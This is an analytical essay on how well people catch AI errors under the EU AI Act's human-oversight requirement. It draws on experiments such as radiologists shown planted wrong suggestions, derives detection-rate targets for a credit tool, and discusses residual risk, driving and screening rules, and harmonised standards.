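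Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants, and users of the generic AI and the fair AI rated their systems equally fair. These side results matter for anyone who plans to measure oversight with a questionnaire.

### People and AI against the better of the two

A meta-analysis can show whether this result is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with an AI system against the person or the system alone, whichever did better. It measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared.

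On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, the combination did worse than the better of the two by an average of 0.27.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the system were better at the task. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the system. When the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system's advice.

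One set of experiments tested people on two tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting bird pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself.

These accuracies also set limits on the detection rate *d* and the false-override rate *f*. With *e* as the share of outputs that are wrong:

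accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* · *d*

In the bird task, the AI's error rate *e* is 27%. Even if people never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers to reach 90% accuracy, a detection rate of 63% or more. In the hotel-review task, even if they corrected nothing, they must have changed at least 4 of every 73 right answers to wrong ones, or 5.5%. If they corrected a fifth of the errors, they made about 13% of the right answers wrong. With the same screen and the same quality of AI, review removed most errors in one task and added errors in the other. A bank could learn which task its situation resembles by having loan officers score some files without the tool.

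The average loss may have shrunk for a time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis shows no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 171 comparisons, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Across all 1,955 results from 420 papers, they did better than people alone by 0.53. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries are probably wrong. The main result is still credible because it closely matches the earlier analysis.

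Neither average predicts the result for a particular tool, because the results vary far more than chance would explain. The experiments also measure the quality of the final decisions, but an overseer under the AI Act has the narrower job of preventing harm from the system's errors. An overseer might do that job well while adding some harmless mistakes.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical researchers have looked more directly at what people do when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

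| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong (*d*) | Right overall, if 12 suggestions in 40 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column follows from the formula above. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer 70% of the time. Only the very experienced readers did better, and only slightly. The inexperienced readers corrected a fifth of the wrong suggestions, but also gave the wrong category for a fifth of the images where the suggestion was right. The detection rates may understate how often readers noticed errors, because a reader who noticed a wrong category but replaced it with another wrong one counts as having missed the error.

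Other medical studies had similar results but don't give a comparable rate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a randomised study found that physicians also followed a large language model when it was wrong.

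Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports a study in which forty clinicians looked for ligament tears on knee MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of their errors, not the share of wrong AI outputs they accepted, so it would stay the same if they made half as many errors of every kind.

People can also fail by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. The physicians consulted the model rather than checking its answers, so the trial measures how much good advice they missed, not how often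 people catch a model's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar result in radiology, where AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because they gave the predictions too little weight.

Evidence on caseworkers is more limited. A randomised trial mentioned in *Due Process on Hold* (2026) found that accurate chatbots can help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. This finding doesn't show how caseworkers respond to wrong answers, which a welfare office would need to know before setting a target.

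The best result comes from a simpler task, checking software transcripts of clinicians' dictated notes. In *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. A reviewer can often recognise a wrong word from its context, whereas a radiologist has no comparable independent record of the right category. Omissions are harder to find, even in notes, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

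### What raises the level

Choosing the right people appears to make a large difference. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and the bird experiment suggests why. But a job title is a poor guide to skill at a particular task, as shown by the recruiters and bankers who did no better than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but their 2026 update found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other people.

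There are good reasons to have overseers form a judgment before they see the output. In Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who first saw a label shifted their ratings towards it, and someone who has already recorded an answer can't be swayed in the same way. A recorded first answer also lets the bank see which errors an officer would have avoided without the tool. But assessing every file in full takes the officer time, which may remove much of the reason for buying the tool. A bank might therefore require a first answer only for refusals, or for a random sample of files.

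A related design, the "evaluative" assistant, sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the judgment to the person throughout. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with a conventional assistant that explained its recommendation. Both were meant to help people who report illegal online content pick the legal provision it breaks. When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative version were 28 percentage points more likely to choose the right provision, and their remaining mistakes were less serious. The advantage appeared with every kind of AI error tested. This is the largest effect of a design change in any of these studies, though it comes from a single experiment on a task quite unlike lending.

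Ordinary explanations have had mixed results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explaining the system's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The recruiters and bankers saw how each characteristic had influenced the AI's grade, but they did not make better choices. In the 2026 update, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

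These findings could all be true, because an explanation may simply make people accept more advice. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and its users correct half of the errors but wrongly override 20% of the right outputs. They end up right 77% of the time. If an explanation leads them to override less, so that they correct only 40% of the errors but wrongly override only 10% of the right outputs, they end up right 85% of the time. Their overall accuracy rises even though their detection rate falls, so a bank that tests explanations should look at both rates.

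*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a research programme with 557 decision-makers in organisations. Transparency features brought their trust closer to what the system deserved, but also made some of them feel less in control, depending on their personality.

AESIA's forced errors and the projected images at airports train overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. The mammogram experiment instead began with ten correct suggestions, and the readers then missed most of the errors. It had no comparison group that met an error early, so it can't show how much the correct suggestions contributed to those misses. Broader training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that physicians may benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI literacy. A bank that trains its officers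 on planted errors would have to test them on different errors afterwards. Otherwise it would only learn whether they remember the examples.

The case for a lower workload is mostly indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the system more when its output is harder to check, and a heavy caseload makes everything harder to check. But more time alone does not solve the problem, since the physicians who gained so little from a language model spent nearly nine minutes on each case. Making the output easier to check, for instance by showing the payslip next to the income figure that the tool read from it, may take fewer resources than giving overseers more time.

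Authority to override is necessary, but the experiments suggest it adds little by itself. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the average result was still a loss. The recruiters and bankers were completely free to reject the AI's advice and did so constantly. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An officer may therefore have formal authority to override and still not use it against the employer's wishes.

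Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be more promising than having the person redo all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. All these patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

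### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his argument that such laws rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. If they can't, the requirement offers false reassurance and "allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability for any harms", because the agencies can always point to a human reviewer.

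Gaube and colleagues reply that people fail under particular conditions, which organisations can change. In their view, effective oversight has to be built from suitable staff, usable technology and an organisation that provides time and clear responsibilities. They concede to Green that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

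The numbers support Green's view of oversight that was not carefully designed. Inexperienced radiologists left four in five wrong suggestions uncorrected, and professionals who had been warned in writing did not filter out discriminatory advice. The problem gets worse as tools improve. If the very experienced radiologists reviewed a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, and still caught wrong results and spoiled right ones at the same rates, they would lower the share of right results from 95% to about 80%. They would probably trust a better system more, so they would spoil fewer right results but might also catch a smaller share of the wrong ones.

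The reply is right that overseers' performance can vary a lot. Experience more than doubled the detection rate for mammograms, changing the form of advice raised the reporting of illegal content by 28 points, and reviewers of dictated notes removed most of the serious errors. These results suggest that people can do the job at least partly, but a deployer can't assume that they are doing it.

The 2024 meta-analysis does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The losses it found were relative to the AI alone. Compared with people alone, people working with AI gained more when the AI was the better performer. A credit tool with a mediocre reviewer may therefore still make fewer mistakes than a loan officer with no tool. That comparison favours using the tool, but it does not show that the reviewer contributed to the improvement.

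These experiments cannot test the accountability part of Green's argument, which concerns what agencies do with a requirement once they have it. A measured detection rate would weaken the loophole, because an agency could no longer cite a reviewer who corrects one error in five as proof that the system is safe.

### Levels by task, and how far they carry over

The table gives detection rates where the studies allow one, and otherwise the nearest available figure.

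| Task | Overseers | Level found | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | Detection rate |
| Rating mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | Detection rate |
| Sorting bird pictures | Study participants | At least 63% | Detection rate, worked out from accuracy |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Study participants | At least 5.5% | False-override rate, worked out from accuracy |
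| Correcting dictated notes | Human reviewers | 88% | Reduction in clinically significant errors |
| Reading knee scans | Clinicians | 45.5% | Share of remaining errors due to automation bias |
| Choosing a legal provision | People reporting online content | 28 points higher | Gain from evaluative design when the AI is wrong |
| Hiring and lending | Recruiters and bankers | About 55% | Share of the strongest recommendations followed |

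The levels measured in experiments carry over poorly to the workplace. Some differences make them too high. In the mammogram experiment, three in ten suggestions were wrong, far more than with most tools a hospital would buy, and overseers find rare errors harder to catch. Participants may also concentrate harder than people do in routine work. Other differences make the laboratory figures too low. A loan officer can phone the applicant or ask a colleague, knows the bank's products, and has more at stake than the few euros that the recruiters and bankers earned.

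Researchers also choose cases with a known right answer, but real oversight often has no such answer, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. Detection rates from experiments are therefore a better guide to how well overseers catch clear errors, such as a misread payslip, than to how well they catch contested ones, such as an unfair ranking.

One trial in real clinics gives some reason to think that people at work copy AI output less than experiments suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had AI assistance from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than guessing. If the assisted physicians had copied the AI's assessments wholesale, their notes should have been easier to identify. However, the trial did not plant any errors, and physicians who ignored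 the AI would have produced the same result.

The direction of the differences carries over better. Overseers probably do better at work, as in the laboratory, when they are good at the task without the tool and can check an output against something they know. On that basis, a target of 85% looks realistic for officers who compare the tool's inputs with documents in the file. For judgments about whether a score is reasonable overall, the only direct detection rates here are below 50%, so a bank that wants 85% would first have to reach it in its own seeded test.

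## Choosing the level

A bank's target depends on how many wrong results it is prepared to let through after review, and on how many new ones its officers create. Knowing what overseers can achieve helps the bank rule out targets they can't meet, but it doesn't justify any particular one. If officers could catch 85% of a credit tool's wrong scores, the share they need to catch may be higher or much lower.

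### From a tolerated error share to a detection rate

Wrong results after review have two sources. The tool gets a share *e* of its scores wrong, and the overseers miss a share 1 − *d* of those. It gets the remaining 1 − *e* right, and the overseers spoil a share *f* of those. Adding the two gives:

final error share = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose that *e* is 4%, *f* is 0.5% and the bank tolerates a final error share of 1%. The false overrides alone make 0.96 × 0.5% = 0.48% of results wrong, which leaves 0.52% for missed errors. Since 4% of scores are wrong before review, the officers may miss at most 0.52 ÷ 4 = 13% of them, so they must catch 87%. For any tolerated share *T*, the same steps give:

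*d* = 1 − [*T* − (1 − *e*)*f*] ÷ *e*

The answer depends heavily on the false-override rate, as the table shows for the same tool and the same 1% limit.

| False-override rate *f* | Results spoiled by overseers | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.24% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 0.48% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 1.44% | Impossible |

If *f* doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the target becomes unachievable in practice, because officers would have to catch 99% of errors and no group of overseers in the studies came near that rate. Once *f* passes about 1.04%, even officers who caught every error would exceed the limit. The bank would then have to reduce false overrides or buy a better tool.

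Telling officers to be more suspicious won't solve the problem, because it only moves their threshold. An officer with a sensitivity of 2 who uses the best possible threshold lowers the final error share only from 4% to about 3.3%. Reaching 1% takes a sensitivity of about 3.7, which is very high. If a seeded test shows that officers are at 2, the bank should make errors easier to see before it asks officers to try harder.

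### Five reference points

The formula turns a tolerated error share into a detection rate, but someone still has to choose that share. The next table applies five possible reference points to the credit tool. The 3% for unaided officers, the 0.8% for the best banks and the share of late corrections are invented for illustration.

| Reference point | Final error share allowed | Detection rate needed | Support in the Act |
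|---|---|---|---|
| The system without oversight | Below 4% | Above 12% | Article 14(2) |
| The unaided human | 3% | 37% | Weak |
| Acceptable residual risk | 1% | 87% | Articles 9(5) and 14(2) |
| Best current practice | 0.8% | 92% | Article 8(1) |
| Time before harm, if a tenth of corrections come too late | 1% | 97% noticed, so that 87% are corrected in time | Article 14(3), "level of autonomy" |

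The European Commission's text of Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The risks determine how many wrong results are tolerable and which kinds matter most. The level of autonomy affects how long a person has before an output takes effect. The context of use affects *e* and *f*, and how easily an applicant can get a mistake corrected later. These factors don't produce a figure, but a provider that set the same target for a mortgage tool and a tool that approves €200 overdrafts would struggle to argue that it was commensurate for both.

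The lowest target is for human review to leave fewer errors than the system would make alone. Review meets this target only if *e* · *d* exceeds (1 − *e*) · *f*, which for this tool means catching more than 12% of errors. Article 14(2) supports requiring at least this, since oversight that adds more errors than it removes can hardly aim to minimise risk. But a bank that met only this condition could leave nearly all of the 400 wrong scores per 10,000 in place, so the condition is better used to decide whether to have review at all.

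Most people first compare the system with an unaided human, but the Act offers little support for this comparison. Article 14(2) concerns the risks that arise when someone uses the system, regardless of what happened before the bank bought it. Unaided human performance can also be a very low standard. If officers working alone got 6% of cases wrong, the tool would meet that standard even with a reviewer who caught nothing. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose borrowers no better than chance, so almost any tool would meet a standard based on their performance.

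An idealised human makes a better benchmark than an average one. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs cars that keep themselves in lane, requires the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could in situations without a specific test. The equivalent for credit would be an experienced underwriter with the full file and enough time. A bank can measure that person's error rate on seeded cases.

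Time limits which corrections count, whereas the other reference points fix a tolerable number of errors. If the tool sends refusals automatically an hour after scoring, and one correction in ten arrives later than that, officers have to notice about 97% of errors to correct 87% in time. It is usually easier to hold the refusals back for longer.

Best current practice is a possible target level because the European Commission's *Article 8* requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". That phrase plainly covers review screens and warning functions, but less clearly covers how well a bank's staff perform. The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN/CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), uses a broader definition that includes processes and services. Under that definition, the state of the art is what people currently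 and generally accept as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A provider could therefore ignore the "evaluative" assistant, which raised correct choices by 28 points in one experiment, until others had adopted it.

Best practice is most useful for raising a target. If comparable banks reach 92% at reasonable expense, a bank that has settled on 87% needs to explain why it can't do the same. Like a baseline, though, best practice doesn't show what level is enough, because even the best bank may review poorly.

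### Acceptable residual risk and the draft standard

Of the five, residual risk has the strongest basis in the Act, because Article 14(2) directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the other requirements are applied. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires the provider to adopt measures such that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

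The words "each hazard" affect how a bank or provider sets its limit. Suppose self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants and 5.5% of their results are wrong after review, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. The average is 1%, so the tool meets the overall limit even though self-employed applicants face eleven times the error rate of other applicants. If the provider treats errors against self-employed applicants as a separate hazard, it has to judge that 5.5% on its own.

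Even after reaching an acceptable level, providers must still eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" (Article 9(5)). If a simple software change would halve the tool's errors, the provider can't refuse to make it on the grounds that officers already bring the final share down to 1%.

Article 9 may contain the Act's best argument for a numerical oversight target. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system complies with the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose. Together, these paragraphs suggest that a provider should choose an oversight metric, such as the detection rate, and a threshold for it before the trial begins. A provider could reply that Article 9(8) concerns software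 performance, and that an inspection is enough to show that people can oversee the system. That reply is convincing for the stop button, but less so for "effectively overseen", which depends on what people do with the system.

Even on the stronger reading, the provider chooses the threshold. The draft standard from CEN/CENELEC, the two European standards bodies, also leaves that choice to the provider. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify the acceptable levels. The provider also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

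The table of contents gives some idea of how providers are supposed to do this. It has separate entries for the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and it places the policy for setting them under management responsibilities. One annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. Another includes a section on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where an acceptable error rate is hardest to defend. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance rather than requirements. The text could still change. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026 and lists publication for 30 March 2027.

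This arrangement leaves the company that sells the tool to decide what share of errors is acceptable, although wrong refusals mostly harm applicants. One defence is that a committee can't know the right error share for every product, from exam software to lifts. Requiring written criteria also lets an inspector ask how the provider arrived at the 1%. But a provider can meet that requirement with lenient criteria.

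Safety law tends to make lenient criteria harder to justify. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act's treatment of residual risk with the "reasonably practicable" test in safety regulation, under which a company keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The paper also calls for stricter controls on severe uses such as biometric identification in public spaces.

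For the credit tool, the test would apply to the next improvement beyond 87%. Suppose two more minutes per file would raise detection to 92%. Over 10,000 applications, that would take 333 extra hours and correct 20 more wrong scores, or about 17 hours of an officer's time for each. For a mortgage that decides where a family lives, 17 hours may well be worth it. For a small overdraft it probably isn't, and 87% would be a defensible place to stop. Someone still has to decide how much it matters to avoid a wrong refusal, but it is easier to argue about 17 hours than about whether 1% is "acceptable".

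The provider's judgement also depends on assumptions about the deployer. Article 9(5) requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have. A provider that calls a final error share of 1% acceptable is assuming that ordinary loan officers will catch 87% of errors and change only 0.5% of correct scores to wrong ones. If trial users catch only 50% of errors, the final error share is about 2.5%, and the provider has to improve the design or show that 2.5% is acceptable.

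### When a wrongful refusal counts for more

So far, every wrong result has counted equally. A bank might consider a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful approval, since a refused applicant may lose a home while the bank can often absorb a bad loan. But a loan someone can't repay also harms the borrower. The target depends on how much weight each kind of error gets, and it depends heavily on whether the officers' own mistakes tend to be wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals.

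Suppose half of the tool's 400 wrong scores per 10,000 lead to wrongful refusals and half to wrongful approvals. If each wrongful refusal counts as three points and each wrongful approval as one, the average error counts as two, so the old limit of 100 wrong results becomes 200 points. With *f* at 0.5%, officers also change 48 right scores to wrong results.

| Where the 48 false overrides lead | Points used | Points left for missed errors | Detection rate needed |
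|---|---|---|---|
| Half to refusals, half to approvals | 96 | 104 | 87% |
| All to wrongful refusals | 144 | 56 | 93% |
| All to wrongful approvals | 48 | 152 | 81% |

All three groups of officers have the same false-override rate. Those who err towards caution by turning down good applicants must catch 93% of the tool's errors to compensate, while those who err towards lending need to catch only 81%. A bank that records *f* as a single figure would miss this difference.

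The weights also justify separate targets. In the first row, officers could catch 92% of wrongful refusals and only 72% of wrongful approvals and still stay within 200 points. The bank could therefore have officers spend more time on refusals. It should also expect them to override a refusal on weaker evidence than an approval, because the best threshold for overriding depends on how serious each mistake is.

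### Numbers for human performance in screening and driving

European health and transport rules already contain numbers for human performance. They show what a justified level looks like, though the justification often does not support the exact figure.

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer, like credit reviewers, look for a few abnormal cases among many normal ones. The fourth edition of the European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis, from 2006, recommended levels for screening programmes but was not legally binding. At women's first screening, a programme was to find at least three times as many cancers as would normally appear in a year without screening, and to recall fewer than 7% of women for further tests, preferably fewer than 5%. Where programmes read images centrally, each radiologist was to read at least 5,000 a year.

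A first screening picks up cancers that have built up over several years, so it should find more than one year's worth. For later screenings the multiple fell to 1.5. Tying the detection target to the local rate of cancer also keeps programmes in low-risk regions from looking worse than they are. The recall limit is meant to spare healthy women needless anxiety and tests, though this doesn't explain why it was 7% rather than 6%. Together, the target and the limit prevent a programme from raising its detection by recalling everyone. A target for *d* with a cap on *f* works the same way for credit review. The guidelines' distinction between acceptable and desirable levels would suit a bank that is still learning what its officers can do.

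UN Regulation 157, used for approving vehicles in Europe, deals with the time a person needs to take over. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the driver needs to take back control, the system issues a "transition demand", and it must escalate the warning no later than four seconds afterwards. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before slowing to a stop, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds.

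The first figure for the takeover time was much lower. In November 2015, a UN working group on automated steering discussed a Japanese driving-simulator study, as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015). The chair concluded that two seconds should be the minimum and that four were appropriate. The Dutch delegate objected that the participants had known something would happen, so the results looked like minimum values. Sweden also had concerns about the figures, while the carmakers' association held that four seconds should be enough. The session ended in a consensus on four seconds under normal conditions.

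The Dutch objection applies equally to a bank that measures its officers in an announced test. It may also help explain why the later regulation allows more time, but the paragraph that sets the ten seconds gives no reason for them. The group did look at further evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* page lists a study on handing back control among its June 2018 papers. The requirement that the warning escalate within four seconds may be left over from the earlier consensus.

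Later research doesn't agree on how much notice drivers need. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Another study found the best reactions at six seconds, and a third found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Research for Britain's Department for Transport, described in IoTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems*, found that phone users took back control faster than others but not necessarily safely. The department thought the varied results raised concerns about whether ten seconds was enough.

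*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that outcomes improve when drivers have more time to take over than they are predicted to need, but get worse when that time is unnecessarily long. The review proposes replacing a fixed time with the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. A bank could set review times in a similar way, allowing more minutes for a file with three income sources than for one with a single salary.

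The most useful feature of the regulation may be that its ten-second requirement applies to the car, not the driver. If the driver never responds, the car stops by itself. When a handover is foreseeable, for instance at a motorway exit, the system has to prompt the driver early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. A credit tool could have an equally safe default by holding every refusal until an officer has confirmed it.

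The regulation also limits how inattentive a driver may become. The system must warn the driver unless at least two signs, such as eye blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must demand a handover. Carmakers choose the signs and must justify their number and combination with documented evidence, but they may not exceed the 30 seconds. Rule-makers could do the same for AI oversight by fixing an outer limit and requiring each provider to justify its own figure within it.

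### Purposes that are not error rates

Some critics would reject the whole calculation because they think oversight protects dignity, accountability and the ability to contest a decision, and a low error share doesn't make up for losing them. Suppose a bank's tool and its reviewers get only one result in 1,000 wrong, but nobody considers an applicant's circumstances or answers for a refusal, and the applicant can't challenge it. Many people would think the bank had wronged even the applicants it was right to refuse.

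The objection has some support in the Act, which protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Gaube and colleagues define oversight around reducing harm, but they still include judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, and let overseers intervene when professional judgement or the law calls for it. A refusal can follow the bank's rules exactly and still seem unfair to an experienced officer. In a seeded test that defines error by those rules, changing that refusal would count as a false override.

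Weighting errors doesn't resolve the objection, because however many points a wrongful refusal counts for, the score still leaves out how the bank treats people it refuses correctly. Inventing a scale for dignity wouldn't help much either, because nobody could say what a score of 70% meant or why 80% would be enough.

A better reply is to set minimum conditions for these purposes, which the bank must meet before anyone looks at its detection rate. For accountability, a named person with authority to change the decision would have to answer for each refusal. For contestability, applicants would need to be able to reach someone who did not make the original decision, present new facts and receive reasons. Dignity is harder to define, but a bank could at least guarantee that a person reads what the applicant has written before it refuses a mortgage. The General Data Protection Regulation already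 takes this approach for certain fully automated decisions, by giving people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Conditions of this kind are separate from accuracy, and doing well on one can't make up for failing the other. For example, a bank whose officers caught 99% of errors would still fail if it had no complaints procedure.

The reply has limits, because a named person may be a clerk who takes the blame but has no time to reopen a file, which Gaube and colleagues describe as responsibility without agency. Counting reopened files helps a little. If reviewers reopen none of 500 contested refusals in a year, an inspector has reason to check whether they can. But no share of successful complaints is the correct target. A low share could mean that the original decisions were good or that reviewers ignored valid complaints, and the inspector would have to read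 some of the files to find out which.

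## What harmonised standards can fix

A provider that picks its own detection rate has to defend that choice alone. The rate would be much easier to defend if it came from a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. The AI Act gives these standards legal weight without making them compulsory. A figure such as 85% could therefore become the normal benchmark for oversight even though it is not in the Act.

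### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985, EU product legislation has stated the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Toy law, for example, forbids small parts that a young child could choke on, and the matching standard describes a test cylinder 31.7 mm wide. If a loose part fits inside, the toy fails. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee an AI system, but there is no comparable test for this yet.

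A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. Human oversight is one of the ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. In February 2026, the European Commission told the EU's ombudsman that seven Commission officials observe the committee's work. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't vote or write the text.

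The national bodies then open the draft to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country may comment, including people who don't belong to a standards organisation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The committee works through the comments, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard once the national bodies approve it.

A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A high-risk system that follows the standard is then presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers. An annex to the standard shows which clauses match which requirements, and the presumption applies only to the requirements listed there. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation, and the Commission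 may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a cited standard required a detection rate of 85%, and trial overseers using a credit tool caught 86% of its errors. An inspector who thought 85% was too low would have to prove that people can't effectively oversee the tool. A provider whose overseers caught only 80% would not automatically be in breach, because it could demonstrate compliance in another way. But it would have to explain why a lower rate is enough for its tool.

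Providers of credit and hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the presumption of conformity matters mainly if an authority investigates. Providers of biometric systems have a further incentive to follow the standards, because they must have an outside body assess the system if they don't apply the standards in full.

### Procedures, levels and measurements

A process standard prescribes an action, such as "test for automation bias". A provider complies by running the test and documenting it. If recruiters in the test accepted nine in ten of a hiring tool's wrong rankings, the provider could still comply, unless another clause required it to act on the result. A performance standard prescribes a result, such as "overseers detect at least 85% of wrong outputs", and lets the provider choose how to achieve it, whether through a better interface, longer review times or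 clearer warnings.

A performance standard would have to contain much more than a percentage. Overseers can catch 85% of absurd errors without being good at catching subtle ones, so the standard would have to specify how difficult the test cases are. It would also have to limit false overrides, specify how much training and time overseers get in the trial, and include a rule for dealing with chance.

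Suppose the provider tests 250 seeded errors and passes if overseers correct at least 213 of them, or 85%. A design whose overseers correct only 83% of errors in the long run would still pass about one time in five. If the pass mark were raised to 223, a design with a long-run rate below 85% would pass no more than 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 90% would fail about three times in ten. These figures treat every seeded error as an independent trial. In practice, some overseers are much better than others, so results would vary more, and the standard would also need to set a minimum number of overseers.

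The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards makes a performance figure harder to include. The Commission says tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern "product design and product properties" rather than a company's competence or resources. A detection rate measured in a bank's own office would probably fail the second criterion, because it partly reflects the bank's staff. A rate measured under fixed trial conditions can more plausibly be called a property of the design, just as braking distance is a property of a car when the test specifies the road surface. Reproducibility would still be a problem, because two laboratories that recruit different people will get different rates.

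A bigger difficulty is that no single target level suits every tool. The table is based on the assumptions that overseers wrongly change 0.5% of correct outputs and that no more than 1% of results should be wrong after review.

| Tool's error share *e* | Wrong results left if overseers catch 85% | Detection rate needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 75% |
| 4% | 1.1% | 87% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 93% |

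A universal 85% target would be higher than necessary for the best tool and too low for the worst. The tolerable share of wrong results also differs between a mortgage and a small overdraft.

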